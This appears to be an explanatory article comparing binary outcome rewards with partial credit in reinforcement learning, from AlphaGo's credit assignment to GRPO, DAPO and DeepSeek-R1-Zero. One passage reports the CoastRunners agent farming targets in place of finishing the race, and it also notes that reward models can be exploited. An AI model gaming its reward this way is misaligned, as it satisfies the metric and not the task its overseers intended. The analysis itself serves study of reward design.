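# Binary outcome rewards versus partial credit in reasoning training

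## How game-playing agents turn a final result into credit for single moves

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and then rewarding it according to the results. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program called a checker decides whether to accept the final answer or finished code, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted attempts more likely. The simplest reward is binary, with 1 for full success and 0 for anything else. Partial credit covers any scheme that distinguishes better from worse attempts or steps short of full success. Code that passes nine out of ten tests might earn 0.9, and a derivation that goes wrong in its last line might earn some credit for the earlier lines.

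The choice between binary outcome rewards and partial credit mixes up two questions: what training should aim for, and which parts of an attempt deserve credit for the result. Researchers building programs to play board games faced both questions long before language models existed. Games have exact rules and a clear winner, which makes it easier to see how the methods work.

### One result for two hundred moves

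A Go program's policy gives each legal move in the current position a probability. Drawing every move from the policy, from the start of the game to the end, produces one complete attempt, called a rollout. (Go programmers also use the word for the quick playouts that a program runs inside its search.) Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo's reward was zero at every move but the last, where a win gave +1 and a loss −1. This is an outcome reward, which arrives once, at the end, and depends only on the final result.

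In a 200-move game, each player makes 100 moves but receives only one reward, at the end. A player who loses after making 99 sound moves and one terrible one receives the same −1 as a player who made 100 bad moves, so the agent can't tell from the reward alone which moves were bad. Working out how much each move contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

The bluntest answer is to hand the whole result to every move, and AlphaGo's designers began with just that when they trained its policy by self-play. For a move aₜ in position sₜ, in a game with final result z, they changed the network's weights θ in proportion to

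z · ∂ log p(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ

The derivative gives the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move more probable. A win shifts them that way for every move the winner made, including blunders, and a loss shifts them the opposite way. This works because a good move appears in more wins than losses, so over enough games the shifts toward it outnumber the shifts away from it. That can take many games. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, its average z is 0.04, but each single result is +1 or −1, so it takes about 2,500 games for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Silver and colleagues' program played 10,000 batches of 128 games in one day on 50 graphics processors. The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the one it started from, a network trained to imitate human experts.

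Some of the noise is avoidable. A win from a position that was already winning is no news, and a baseline strips out the part of the result that was to be expected: the trainer subtracts an expected result b(s) from z before multiplying. Oddly enough, this leaves the average update exactly where it was. The probabilities of all the moves in a position add up to 1 however the weights change, and so

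Σₐ p(a | s) · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σₐ p(a | s) = 0

Subtracting a baseline from the final result doesn't change the average update over many games, as long as the baseline depends only on the position and not on the move chosen there. A well-chosen baseline makes the updates less erratic. The difference between the result and the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a move or a whole rollout did than expected. Its sign determines whether the move becomes more or less probable, and its size determines by how much. AlphaGo's designers used a second neural network as the baseline, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm for training language models, uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same problem.

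### Keeping a running estimate of the result

That second network learns a value function, an estimate of the expected final reward z from the current position s if both players follow a given policy: v(s) = E[z | s]. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the probability of winning. An exact value under perfect play exists in principle, but Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves. No computer can search every possible continuation, so the value has to be estimated.

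An agent that estimates its chance of winning after each move can credit each move with the change in that estimate. Suppose a player starts a short game with a 0.50 chance of winning. The estimate rises to 0.55 after the first move and falls to 0.20 after the second, and the player loses after the third.

| Move | Estimate before | Estimate or result after | Credit as change in estimate | Credit as result minus estimate before |
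|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 (loss) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The changes in the estimate add up to +0.05 − 0.35 − 0.20 = −0.50, which is the result (0) minus the starting estimate (0.50). That is no accident of the numbers. Each estimate in the middle of the game enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so for a game of any length

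Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = z − V(s₀)

where the result z stands in for the last estimate. The right-hand column of the table shows the credit that comes from using the value as a baseline, z − v(sₜ), which is how Silver and colleagues used it. Each move there answers for everything that happened after it, so a sound first move takes −0.50 for a blunder that came later. Over many games this evens out. Crediting the change in the estimate gets it right within the single game: the first move earns a little, and the second takes most of the blame.

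This works only if the estimates are accurate. If the network had rated the position after the first move at 0.80, the credits would have been +0.30, −0.60 and −0.20. They would still add up to −0.50, but the first move would get six times the credit it deserves. Estimates taken at a player's own turns also depend on the opponent's reply as much as on the player's move, so a change in the estimate is one noisy measurement of a move's advantage.

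So where do good estimates come from? Temporal-difference learning uses each estimate to correct the one before it. After every move,

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

with a small step size α, and at the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. With α = 0.1 the lost game above changes 0.50 to 0.505, 0.55 to 0.515 and 0.20 to 0.18. At first only the last estimate registers the loss. When another game passes through similar positions, the lowered 0.18 drags down the estimate before it, and over many games the effect of the loss works its way back towards the opening.

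The alternative is to wait for the end and move every estimate towards the result, which gives 0.45, 0.495 and 0.18. This is more direct, but each position's label is then affected by chance events in all the play that followed. Temporal-difference learning has less of this noise, but an error in one estimate spreads to its neighbours. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists a practical pitfall for each method: trusting estimates from complete games too early, and forgetting that temporal-difference learning bootstraps, meaning that it builds estimates on other estimates.

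*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, traces the idea to a program that played checkers. A neural network later used it to reach superhuman play in backgammon. It worked less well in Go, where two programs that used it, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

### The value networks of AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's designers instead trained the value network on final results. In their first attempt, they took complete games between human players, labelled every position with the winner and trained the network to predict the label. This failed because the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one label, so a 200-move game provides 200 examples with about as much independent information as one.

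The remedy was a training set of 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. To make one example, the program picked a random point in the game, played up to it with the policy that imitated humans, made one random legal move, and finished the game with the stronger policy. It kept only the position right after the random move and the eventual winner. Training on this set brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234, leaving almost no gap between them. One pass through the network then judged a position nearly as accurately as playing it out many times with the strong policy, using 15,000 times less computation.

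The value network helped more in search than as a baseline for training the policy. Silver and colleagues first trained the policy with the baseline set to zero, then again with the value network as the baseline, and reported only a small boost.

AlphaGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations selectively. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest score. The score is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, plus a bonus that is larger for moves the policy favours and shrinks as the move is visited more often. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation,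 it plays the move with the most visits. AlphaGo with this mixed evaluation won at least 95% of games against variants that used only the value network or only playouts.

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind presented in 2017, did away with human games and with the quick playouts. It has one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v, and it improves by going round a loop:

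1. The current network plays against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search yields a new set of move probabilities, π, from the number of visits to each move.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every stored position with z = +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was.
3. Training shifts the weights to reduce the loss (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term brings the predicted value closer to the result, the second brings the network's own move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
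4. The updated network guides the searches in the next games. AlphaGo Zero added a gate here: a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

The second term of that loss gives credit to single moves before anyone has won. For example, early in a game the network might give a move a probability of 0.30, but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through it because the positions beyond it get better evaluations than those beyond its rivals. Training then pulls the move's probability from 0.30 towards 0.75, whether the player goes on to win or lose that game. The final result acts only through the value estimate v, which shapes later searches. This estimate was a modest aid to policy training in AlphaGo, but practically all the credit assignment in AlphaGo Zero depends on it.

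Silver and colleagues trained the first version for about three days and 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the world-class professional Lee Sedol. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Chess games often end in draws, so they scored results as −1, 0 or +1, and v became an estimate of the expected result instead of the probability of winning. A draw is a real outcome under the rules of chess, and no designer had to decide its value, although scoring it as 0 looks like partial credit. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

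### Why a game position has a learnable value

These methods depended on games having exact rules and clear results. A program can try any legal move and know which position follows, and the game ends with an indisputable result. Getting such a result in Go took some care, because the usual scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a fully mechanical variant, and DeepMind returned to Chinese rules for its evaluation matches.

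Go positions are also compact, since a 19 × 19 grid with a little recent history holds everything that matters to the outcome. A pattern of stones means much the same in one part of the board as in another, which suits the convolutional networks used in AlphaGo, a design taken from image recognition. Silver and colleagues thought that having only wins and losses as results may also help a network learn. This would be a small point in favour of binary outcomes, but they did not test it.

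Self-play can also keep producing new games without any human having to play or annotate them. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used 29 million games over 40 days. Generating games this way can take a lot of computation, and AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to do it.

Even with this abundance, the final result provides little training signal. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tried to reproduce this kind of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors and identified the shortage of value labels as a central difficulty, with "only one noisy binary result per entire game". Searching less at each move would produce more games, but the policy needs deep searches to learn from. At the start of its main run, Wu's program, KataGo, therefore ran deep searches of 600 simulations on a quarter of the turns and searches of 100 on the rest, and it trained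 only on positions from the deep searches. Without this mix of search depths, training to the same strength took about 1.37 times as long.

Reasoning in text keeps some of these conveniences. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same terms to language models. The policy is the language model, the position is the problem plus everything written so far, and a move may be one token (a word or a piece of a word), one reasoning step or an entire solution. For a mathematics problem, the next position is as predictable as in Go, because each move adds its text to what is already written. But text has no equivalent of the small board on which the same patterns recur by the million. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried an AlphaGo-style search on reasoning text and gave it up.

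### Winning, or winning by more

Value estimates help divide credit for a game's result among its moves, but designers must first decide what counts as a good result.

AlphaGo's training counted only whether it won. By that measure, its 2.5-point win in the first formal game against Fan Hui was equal to a win by a much larger margin. But the final margin in Go is an exact number available from every game, and it carries far more information than a single bit, so discarding it seems wasteful.

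Rewarding only the win or loss, rather than the margin, matters when a program must choose between a safe move and a bold one. Suppose the safe move always wins by half a point, while the bold move wins by 30.5 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses by half a point. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the safe move, because it wins with probability 1.00 rather than 0.90. A program that maximises its expected margin plays the bold move, which averages 27.4 points rather than 0.5, and so loses one in ten games that it could have won for certain. More training won't fix this, because the bold move is the correct choice for maximising the expected margin.

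KataGo does reward the score, as a secondary aim. For a final margin x, its search maximises

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search, and c sets the weight of the score. Wu began with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. Because the arctangent flattens out, a huge lead is worth little more than a large one, and the search has no reason to chase unlikely windfalls. Wu's purpose was practical. A program that cares about points is more useful to people who analyse their own games, and it plays better handicap games, in which one side starts with free moves.

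Even a modest bonus for the margin can change which move the formula ranks first, so a "secondary" score term can matter even when the win is not safe. With x₀ = 0, b = 19 and c = 0.5, the safe move above comes to 1.01 and the bold one to 1.09. The bold move's chance of winning is ten percentage points lower, which lowers its value by 0.2, but its thirty extra points on the board add nearly 0.3. It still comes out ahead with c at 0.4. The example is artificial, and KataGo was plainly a very strong player. After 19 days it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. None of Wu's comparison runs isolates the score term, so its effect on the number of games won is unknown.

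Wu found another use for the same information, and it leaves the aim alone. Besides the winner, KataGo's network has to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. These are extra questions in training, with no reward attached. In two-day runs the version without them reached a rating of 1139 on the Elo scale, against 1329 for the full program, and it needed about 1.65 times as long to reach a given strength. That was the largest effect of any component Wu removed. (The comparison may not be perfectly clean, since the search also relies on the score prediction for its bonus.)

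Wu's explanation is about credit assignment. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. A map of which player owned each point at the end shows the error in the corner, so the correction is applied there. Wu suggests that when a target is a sum, conjunction or disjunction of smaller events, predicting those events as well will probably help. The verdict of a checker that accepts a program only if it passes every test is one such conjunction.

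A poorly chosen reward can cause much worse failures than a risky move in Go. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016 in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Human players aim to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than it could have by completing the course. The game's designers presumably placed the targets to lead players round the track, but rewarding the agent for hitting them led it to abandon the race.

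### Changing the aim and sharing out the credit

In the boat race and in the choice between the safe and the bold move, extra points changed which behaviour scored best. A value estimate used as in the worked example does not do this. The credits in a game add up to the result minus the starting estimate, which is the same whatever the player does next, so one game can collect more total credit than another only by ending better. Unlike partial credit in the reward, which changes what the training maximises, an accurate value estimate changes only how the credit for the result is divided among the moves. An inaccurate estimate can still encourage the wrong moves until more results correct it. Partial credit and value estimates are easy to confuse because both put a number on an unfinished game, and "confusing reward with value" is the first pitfall on Bista's list.

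Partial credit can enter a language model's reasoning training in three places. The trainer can grade the final result on a scale, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. The trainer can also score individual steps, usually with a process reward model, a second model trained to rate each step of a written solution. Or the trainer can use a critic, the counterpart of AlphaGo's value network, to estimate the chance of success from the text so far. Grading the final result on a scale changes the training objective, and so, in general, does adding step scores directly to the reward. A critic's estimates leave the objective unchanged, provided that they are accurate.

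## Training on right-or-wrong results alone

A language model trained without partial credit learns much as AlphaGo's policy did in self-play, with tokens in place of moves. The main difference is in the baseline, which is the result to expect from an attempt. The trainer can have the model attempt the same mathematics problem any number of times, and so can estimate the baseline for one attempt from the results of the others.

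### From one problem to one update

Suppose a competition problem has the answer 204. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of N separate solutions. It draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. The checker picks out each final answer and compares it with 204. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The reasoning plays no part in this.
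3. The trainer converts the N rewards into N advantages.
4. The trainer applies each rollout's advantage to all of its tokens, adds up the effects over the group and over the other problems in the batch, and shifts the weights.

The usual formula for the third step is GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They wanted to do without a value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. For rewards r₁ to r_N, the advantage of rollout i is

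Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. (Software that divides by N − 1 in the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out that with binary rewards, the advantage depends only on the fraction q of the group that succeeded. It is √((1 − q)/q) for a success and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure. Some trainers score failures as −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference after this normalisation.

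The fourth step uses AlphaGo's update rule with the advantage in place of the game result. Rollout i contributes

Aᵢ · Σₜ ∂ log p(oₜ | problem, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) / ∂θ

where oₜ is its t-th token. If the successful solution is 5,000 tokens long, all 5,000 get +2.65.

Training systems usually make several updates from one collection of rollouts, so by the last update the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. To account for this, the trainer weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping stops the trainer from pushing a token's probability further once this ratio passes a limit. The usual limit of 20% restricts rare tokens the most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28% so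 that unlikely tokens can gain more probability.

### Comparing a rollout with the others in its group

GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the mean, which bends the rule that a baseline must not depend on the choice that it helps to judge. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the others instead:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. But the RLOO advantage equals N/(N − 1) times the difference between the rollout's reward and the mean of all N rewards, so including the rollout's own reward only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. With eight rollouts, raising the learning rate by one-seventh would undo the shrinkage. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect.

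| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure | RLOO, success | RLOO, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success counts 2.65 times as much as a success in an evenly split group under GRPO, and 1.75 times as much under RLOO. Over many rollouts, RLOO's average update on a problem follows the gradient of p, the chance of solving it. With large groups, GRPO's average update follows that gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), which amounts to maximising 2·arcsin(√p) rather than p. This division multiplies the gradient by about 10 at p = 0.01 and by 2 at p = 0.5. Both methods push towards more successes on every problem, but they make different trade-offs when progress on one problem reduces progress on another.

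The choice seems to matter little in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. All three performed about equally well on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every one of them equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has then written N solutions for nothing. For a problem with success chance p, this happens with probability

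pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01 and N = 16, the chance that every attempt fails and the group is wasted is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. The chance that all sixteen succeed is negligible. Groups are wasted just as often on a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, though the model also has less left to learn from it.

When a problem is very hard, increasing the group size only slowly raises the chance of getting both a success and a failure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that a problem with a success rate of p = 0.01 needs 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of getting both. If the trainer instead samples one rollout at a time and stops once it has both, the expected number of rollouts is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01.

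They also measured the waste while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on about 18,000 problems with eight rollouts each. Early on, the share of problems on which all eight rollouts failed peaked near 95%. The share of rollouts that contributed to an update never exceeded 60%, and after 1,000 iterations it had fallen to about 20%, because the model now solved many problems every time. It still failed all eight rollouts on roughly a fifth of the problems.

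Binary rewards are part of the problem, since a reward for the fraction of tests passed could give two failing programs different scores. But several remedies don't change the reward.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest approach is filtering. *DAPO* uses a version called dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling further problems until the batch is full. This requires extra generation, and the amount varies by batch. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a system that waits for all its rollouts spends most of that time waiting for the longest ones. Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with short numerical answers, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any part of the recipe, but the researchers added dynamic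 sampling last, so its effect alone might be larger or smaller.

A version that uses less compute drops the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and trains on the smaller batch that remains. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached higher final performance than including those groups when averaging the update.

Filtering fills the batch with more useful groups, but it doesn't help find the first success on a hard problem. It is usually criticized for discarding hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) correctly notes that *DAPO*'s method biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, but plain GRPO has the same bias, because an all-wrong group contributes nothing there either.

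Another approach is to choose problems of suitable difficulty in the first place. Khatri and colleagues tracked each problem's pass rate and permanently removed those the model had solved at least 90% of the time, reasoning that an easy problem usually stays easy. This also raised the level that training eventually reached. Removing hard problems is riskier. After sixteen failures in a row, a trainer can't tell whether the model's chance of success is 0.01 or zero, and removing the problem also removes whatever the model might have learned from it later.

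The remaining option is to use more rollouts on hard problems. Li and colleagues keep the total number of rollouts fixed and divide them according to each problem's estimated training value. This estimate is the chance that a group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers, multiplied by p(1 − p)², where p is the model's success rate on the problem. The second factor approximates how much one update would raise the success rate, and it is largest at p = 1/3. The success rates come from the previous pass through the data, so they are always somewhat out of date. Some problems received as many as 93 rollouts, while problems the model already solved reliably received fewer.

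Across four small models, this improved average benchmark scores by about 2 to 4 points over ordinary GRPO. It helped less on the hardest problems. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed every attempt on 3,596 problems, compared with 3,793 under equal allocation. Directing rollouts to the problems where they are useful seems to matter more than using larger groups for every problem. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem, with fewer problems per batch as the groups grew, and saw essentially no change.

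A trainer can also give rare successes more weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies *DAPO* to amplify their advantages, in fewer than 30 lines of code. This can't help when every answer in a group is wrong.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

In a mixed group, the rewards show which solutions worked, but not which parts of them. For example, one rollout might set up the right equation, solve it, and then miscopy 204 as 240 in the last line. Every correct step before the slip gets −0.38. Another rollout might make a false claim, reach an absurd result, start again and arrive at 204. Its false claim gets +2.65, the same as the step that corrected it. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a model that guesses among four options gets the full reward a quarter of the time for reasoning that may be worthless.

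Trainers cap the length of a rollout, and by default a solution that reaches the cap is cut off and counts as wrong, even if its reasoning is sound. *DAPO* had been penalizing some good reasoning this way. When *DAPO* left truncated solutions out of the update, the model's AIME score rose from 30% to 36%.

Giving every token the same advantage does less damage than it might seem to, because the effect on each token also depends on its probability. For each token the model wrote, the update pushes the raw score that the network converts into a probability. This push is proportional to A · (1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. With an advantage of 2.65, a token with a probability of 0.999 gets a push of 0.003, while one with a probability of 0.3 gets 1.85. Most of the text in a solution is routine continuation, such as the second half of a word or the next line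 of simple algebra, and the update has little effect on it.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the routine tokens contribute. The researchers sorted tokens by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind at a time. Training only on low-entropy tokens from successful solutions improved the model quickly at first, then stalled. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average AIME accuracy, and it trailed by 12% on pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. With tokens from failed solutions, the model also learned faster from the high-entropy ones, by a factor of about 1.5.

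Their theoretical argument is that a token's entropy is an upper limit on how much information it can carry about the final result. A token can have high entropy and still have no bearing on the answer, as when a model gives "thus" and "hence" similar probabilities. So entropy helps to locate the decisions, but it doesn't show which were good. The experiments used only one model and one exam, but they suggest that much of the credit GRPO assigns uniformly goes to tokens where it has little lasting benefit.

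### How averaging sorts good steps from bad

Training works in spite of all this because averaging favours the better choices, as it did in AlphaGo's self-play. Imagine a geometry problem that the model attacks with coordinates half the time, succeeding in 30% of those attempts, and by chasing angles the other half, succeeding in 10%. Its overall success chance is 20%. With 0.2 as the baseline, a success earns +0.8 and a failure −0.2, so the average credit for each choice is

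coordinates: 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10

angles: 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.10

Most attempts with coordinates fail, and each failure makes the model less likely to choose them again. But the choice still earns an average credit of +0.10, which is exactly its advantage over the model's usual performance. It takes about 84 attempts with coordinates for that average to be two standard errors above zero. A step that doesn't affect the result earns an average credit of zero.

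Some of the cancelling happens within a single group. If all eight solutions open with the same correct sentence but only one reaches the right answer, the advantages on that sentence's tokens add up to 2.65 − 7 × 0.378 ≈ 0, so the update makes the sentence neither more nor less likely.

This cancellation is exact only if every token carries the same weight. The original GRPO instead averages over the tokens of each solution first and then over the solutions, so a token in a 10,000-token failed solution gets a tenth of the penalty of one in a 1,000-token failed solution. *DAPO* argues that this penalizes long, repetitive gibberish too little, and it weights all tokens equally instead. With this change, its AIME score rose by only one point, but training became more stable. Most software libraries for this kind of training have since adopted the token-level version, according to *PrAg-PO*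 (2026).

Averaging over many rollouts removes the effect of luck, but it can't correct for flaws the checker doesn't detect. If an unsound shortcut reliably produces the right final answer, it gets positive credit on average, and sampling more rollouts won't change that.

Earlier researchers often found that learning from whole-sequence rewards was too noisy for text generation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that those experiments started from untrained or weak models. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates vary far less than the size of its vocabulary would suggest. To test this, they varied how much training relied on value estimates for unfinished text, which reduce noise but introduce errors of their own. Reward was highest when training used the full final result, and fell steadily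 as reliance on the estimates grew.

However, those rewards came from a model of human preferences, and the tasks were writing summaries and assistant replies. A preference score gives some information about every reply, whereas a checker gives zero to both a near miss and nonsense. The results from Ahmadian and colleagues therefore make it plausible that reasoning training can tolerate noise, but they don't show this for hard problems with long solutions.

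### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave the first large public demonstration. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath* had used GRPO with scores from a learned reward model, but the scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from fixed rules, partly because DeepSeek's researchers considered learned reward models too easy to exploit.

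The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each update used 32 questions, for a total of 512 solutions. For mathematics, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming contests, a compiler and a set of test cases checked each solution. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

A second reward, with equal weight, went to solutions that enclosed their reasoning in the prescribed tags. The total reward was therefore not strictly binary, and a wrong answer with the tags could score above a wrong answer without them. In a group where every answer is wrong, this difference produces advantages that train the model only on formatting. Once all the solutions in a group use the tags, they all receive the same format reward, which cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's mean.

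The model's AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, which used about 5.3 million rollouts. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it received no specific reward for either. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers made room for longer solutions by doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

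The model also mixed languages and its output was hard to read, but these rewards penalized neither problem. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, even though this slightly reduced performance.

R1-Zero showed that a capable model can become a strong reasoner when trained only on right-or-wrong results and a small reward for format. The starting model mattered because it already solved 15.6% of AIME problems, so many groups of its sampled answers contained both right and wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that its pretraining data included many answers written by other AI models. They did not train a comparable model with partial credit at the same scale, so the result does not show that binary rewards are better.

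### Since R1-Zero

Plain GRPO was not enough to reproduce DeepSeek's result. *DAPO* reports that it reached only 30% on AIME with Qwen2.5-32B, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. With all of the paper's changes, the score rose to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The paper's reward is not purely right-or-wrong, however, because solutions longer than 16,384 tokens incur a penalty that grows with length, up to a full point at 20,480.

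Other projects used simpler rewards. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward of 0 or 1 from a rule-based checker. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness and drops format rewards because they can discourage exploration.

The most thorough test of how far this kind of training can go is the study by Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it. They found that the pass rate R on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation C:

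R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours closely predicted the second half. Training on checked results therefore improves a model predictably, but only up to a limit that more computation with the same recipe does not raise.

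Some choices do change the ceiling. In one early comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, which was a larger change than any choice of advantage formula produced. Whether partial credit would also raise the ceiling remains open, because the study varied almost everything else and left denser rewards to future work.

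## Rewarding the fraction of tests passed

To check a program, a checker runs it on a set of test inputs and compares each output with the expected one. A binary reward registers only whether the program passed every test. The pass-rate reward uses the rest of the information:

r = (tests passed) / (all tests)

Like the final margin in Go, the fraction of tests passed is available from every attempt without extra work. It also seems to solve the problem of groups that provide no training signal, because programs that all fail can still earn different rewards.

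### Four programs that all fail

Suppose the model writes four programs for a problem with 10 tests, and none of them passes all 10. The first tries every possibility. It gets the 8 small inputs right but runs out of time on the 2 large ones. The second uses the fast algorithm the problem calls for, but its main loop starts one position too late, so it passes only 3 tests. The third uses a wrong method that happens to pass 5, and the fourth crashes on every test. The mean reward is 0.4.

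| Program | Tests passed | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | Advantage with a binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow brute force | 8 | +0.4 | +1.37 | 0 |
| Nearly correct | 3 | −0.1 | −0.34 | 0 |
| Wrong idea | 5 | +0.1 | +0.34 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | −0.4 | −1.37 | 0 |

With a binary reward, this group would leave the model unchanged. The pass-rate reward makes the brute-force program more likely and the nearly correct one less likely. A programmer would prefer the nearly correct program, since it needs one small fix while the brute-force program needs a new algorithm.

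Adding a correct program to the group only partly helps. If a fifth program passes all 10 tests, the mean reward rises to 0.52, so the correct program gets +0.48 but the slow one still gets +0.28. Under a binary reward, the correct program would get +0.8 and each of the others −0.2.

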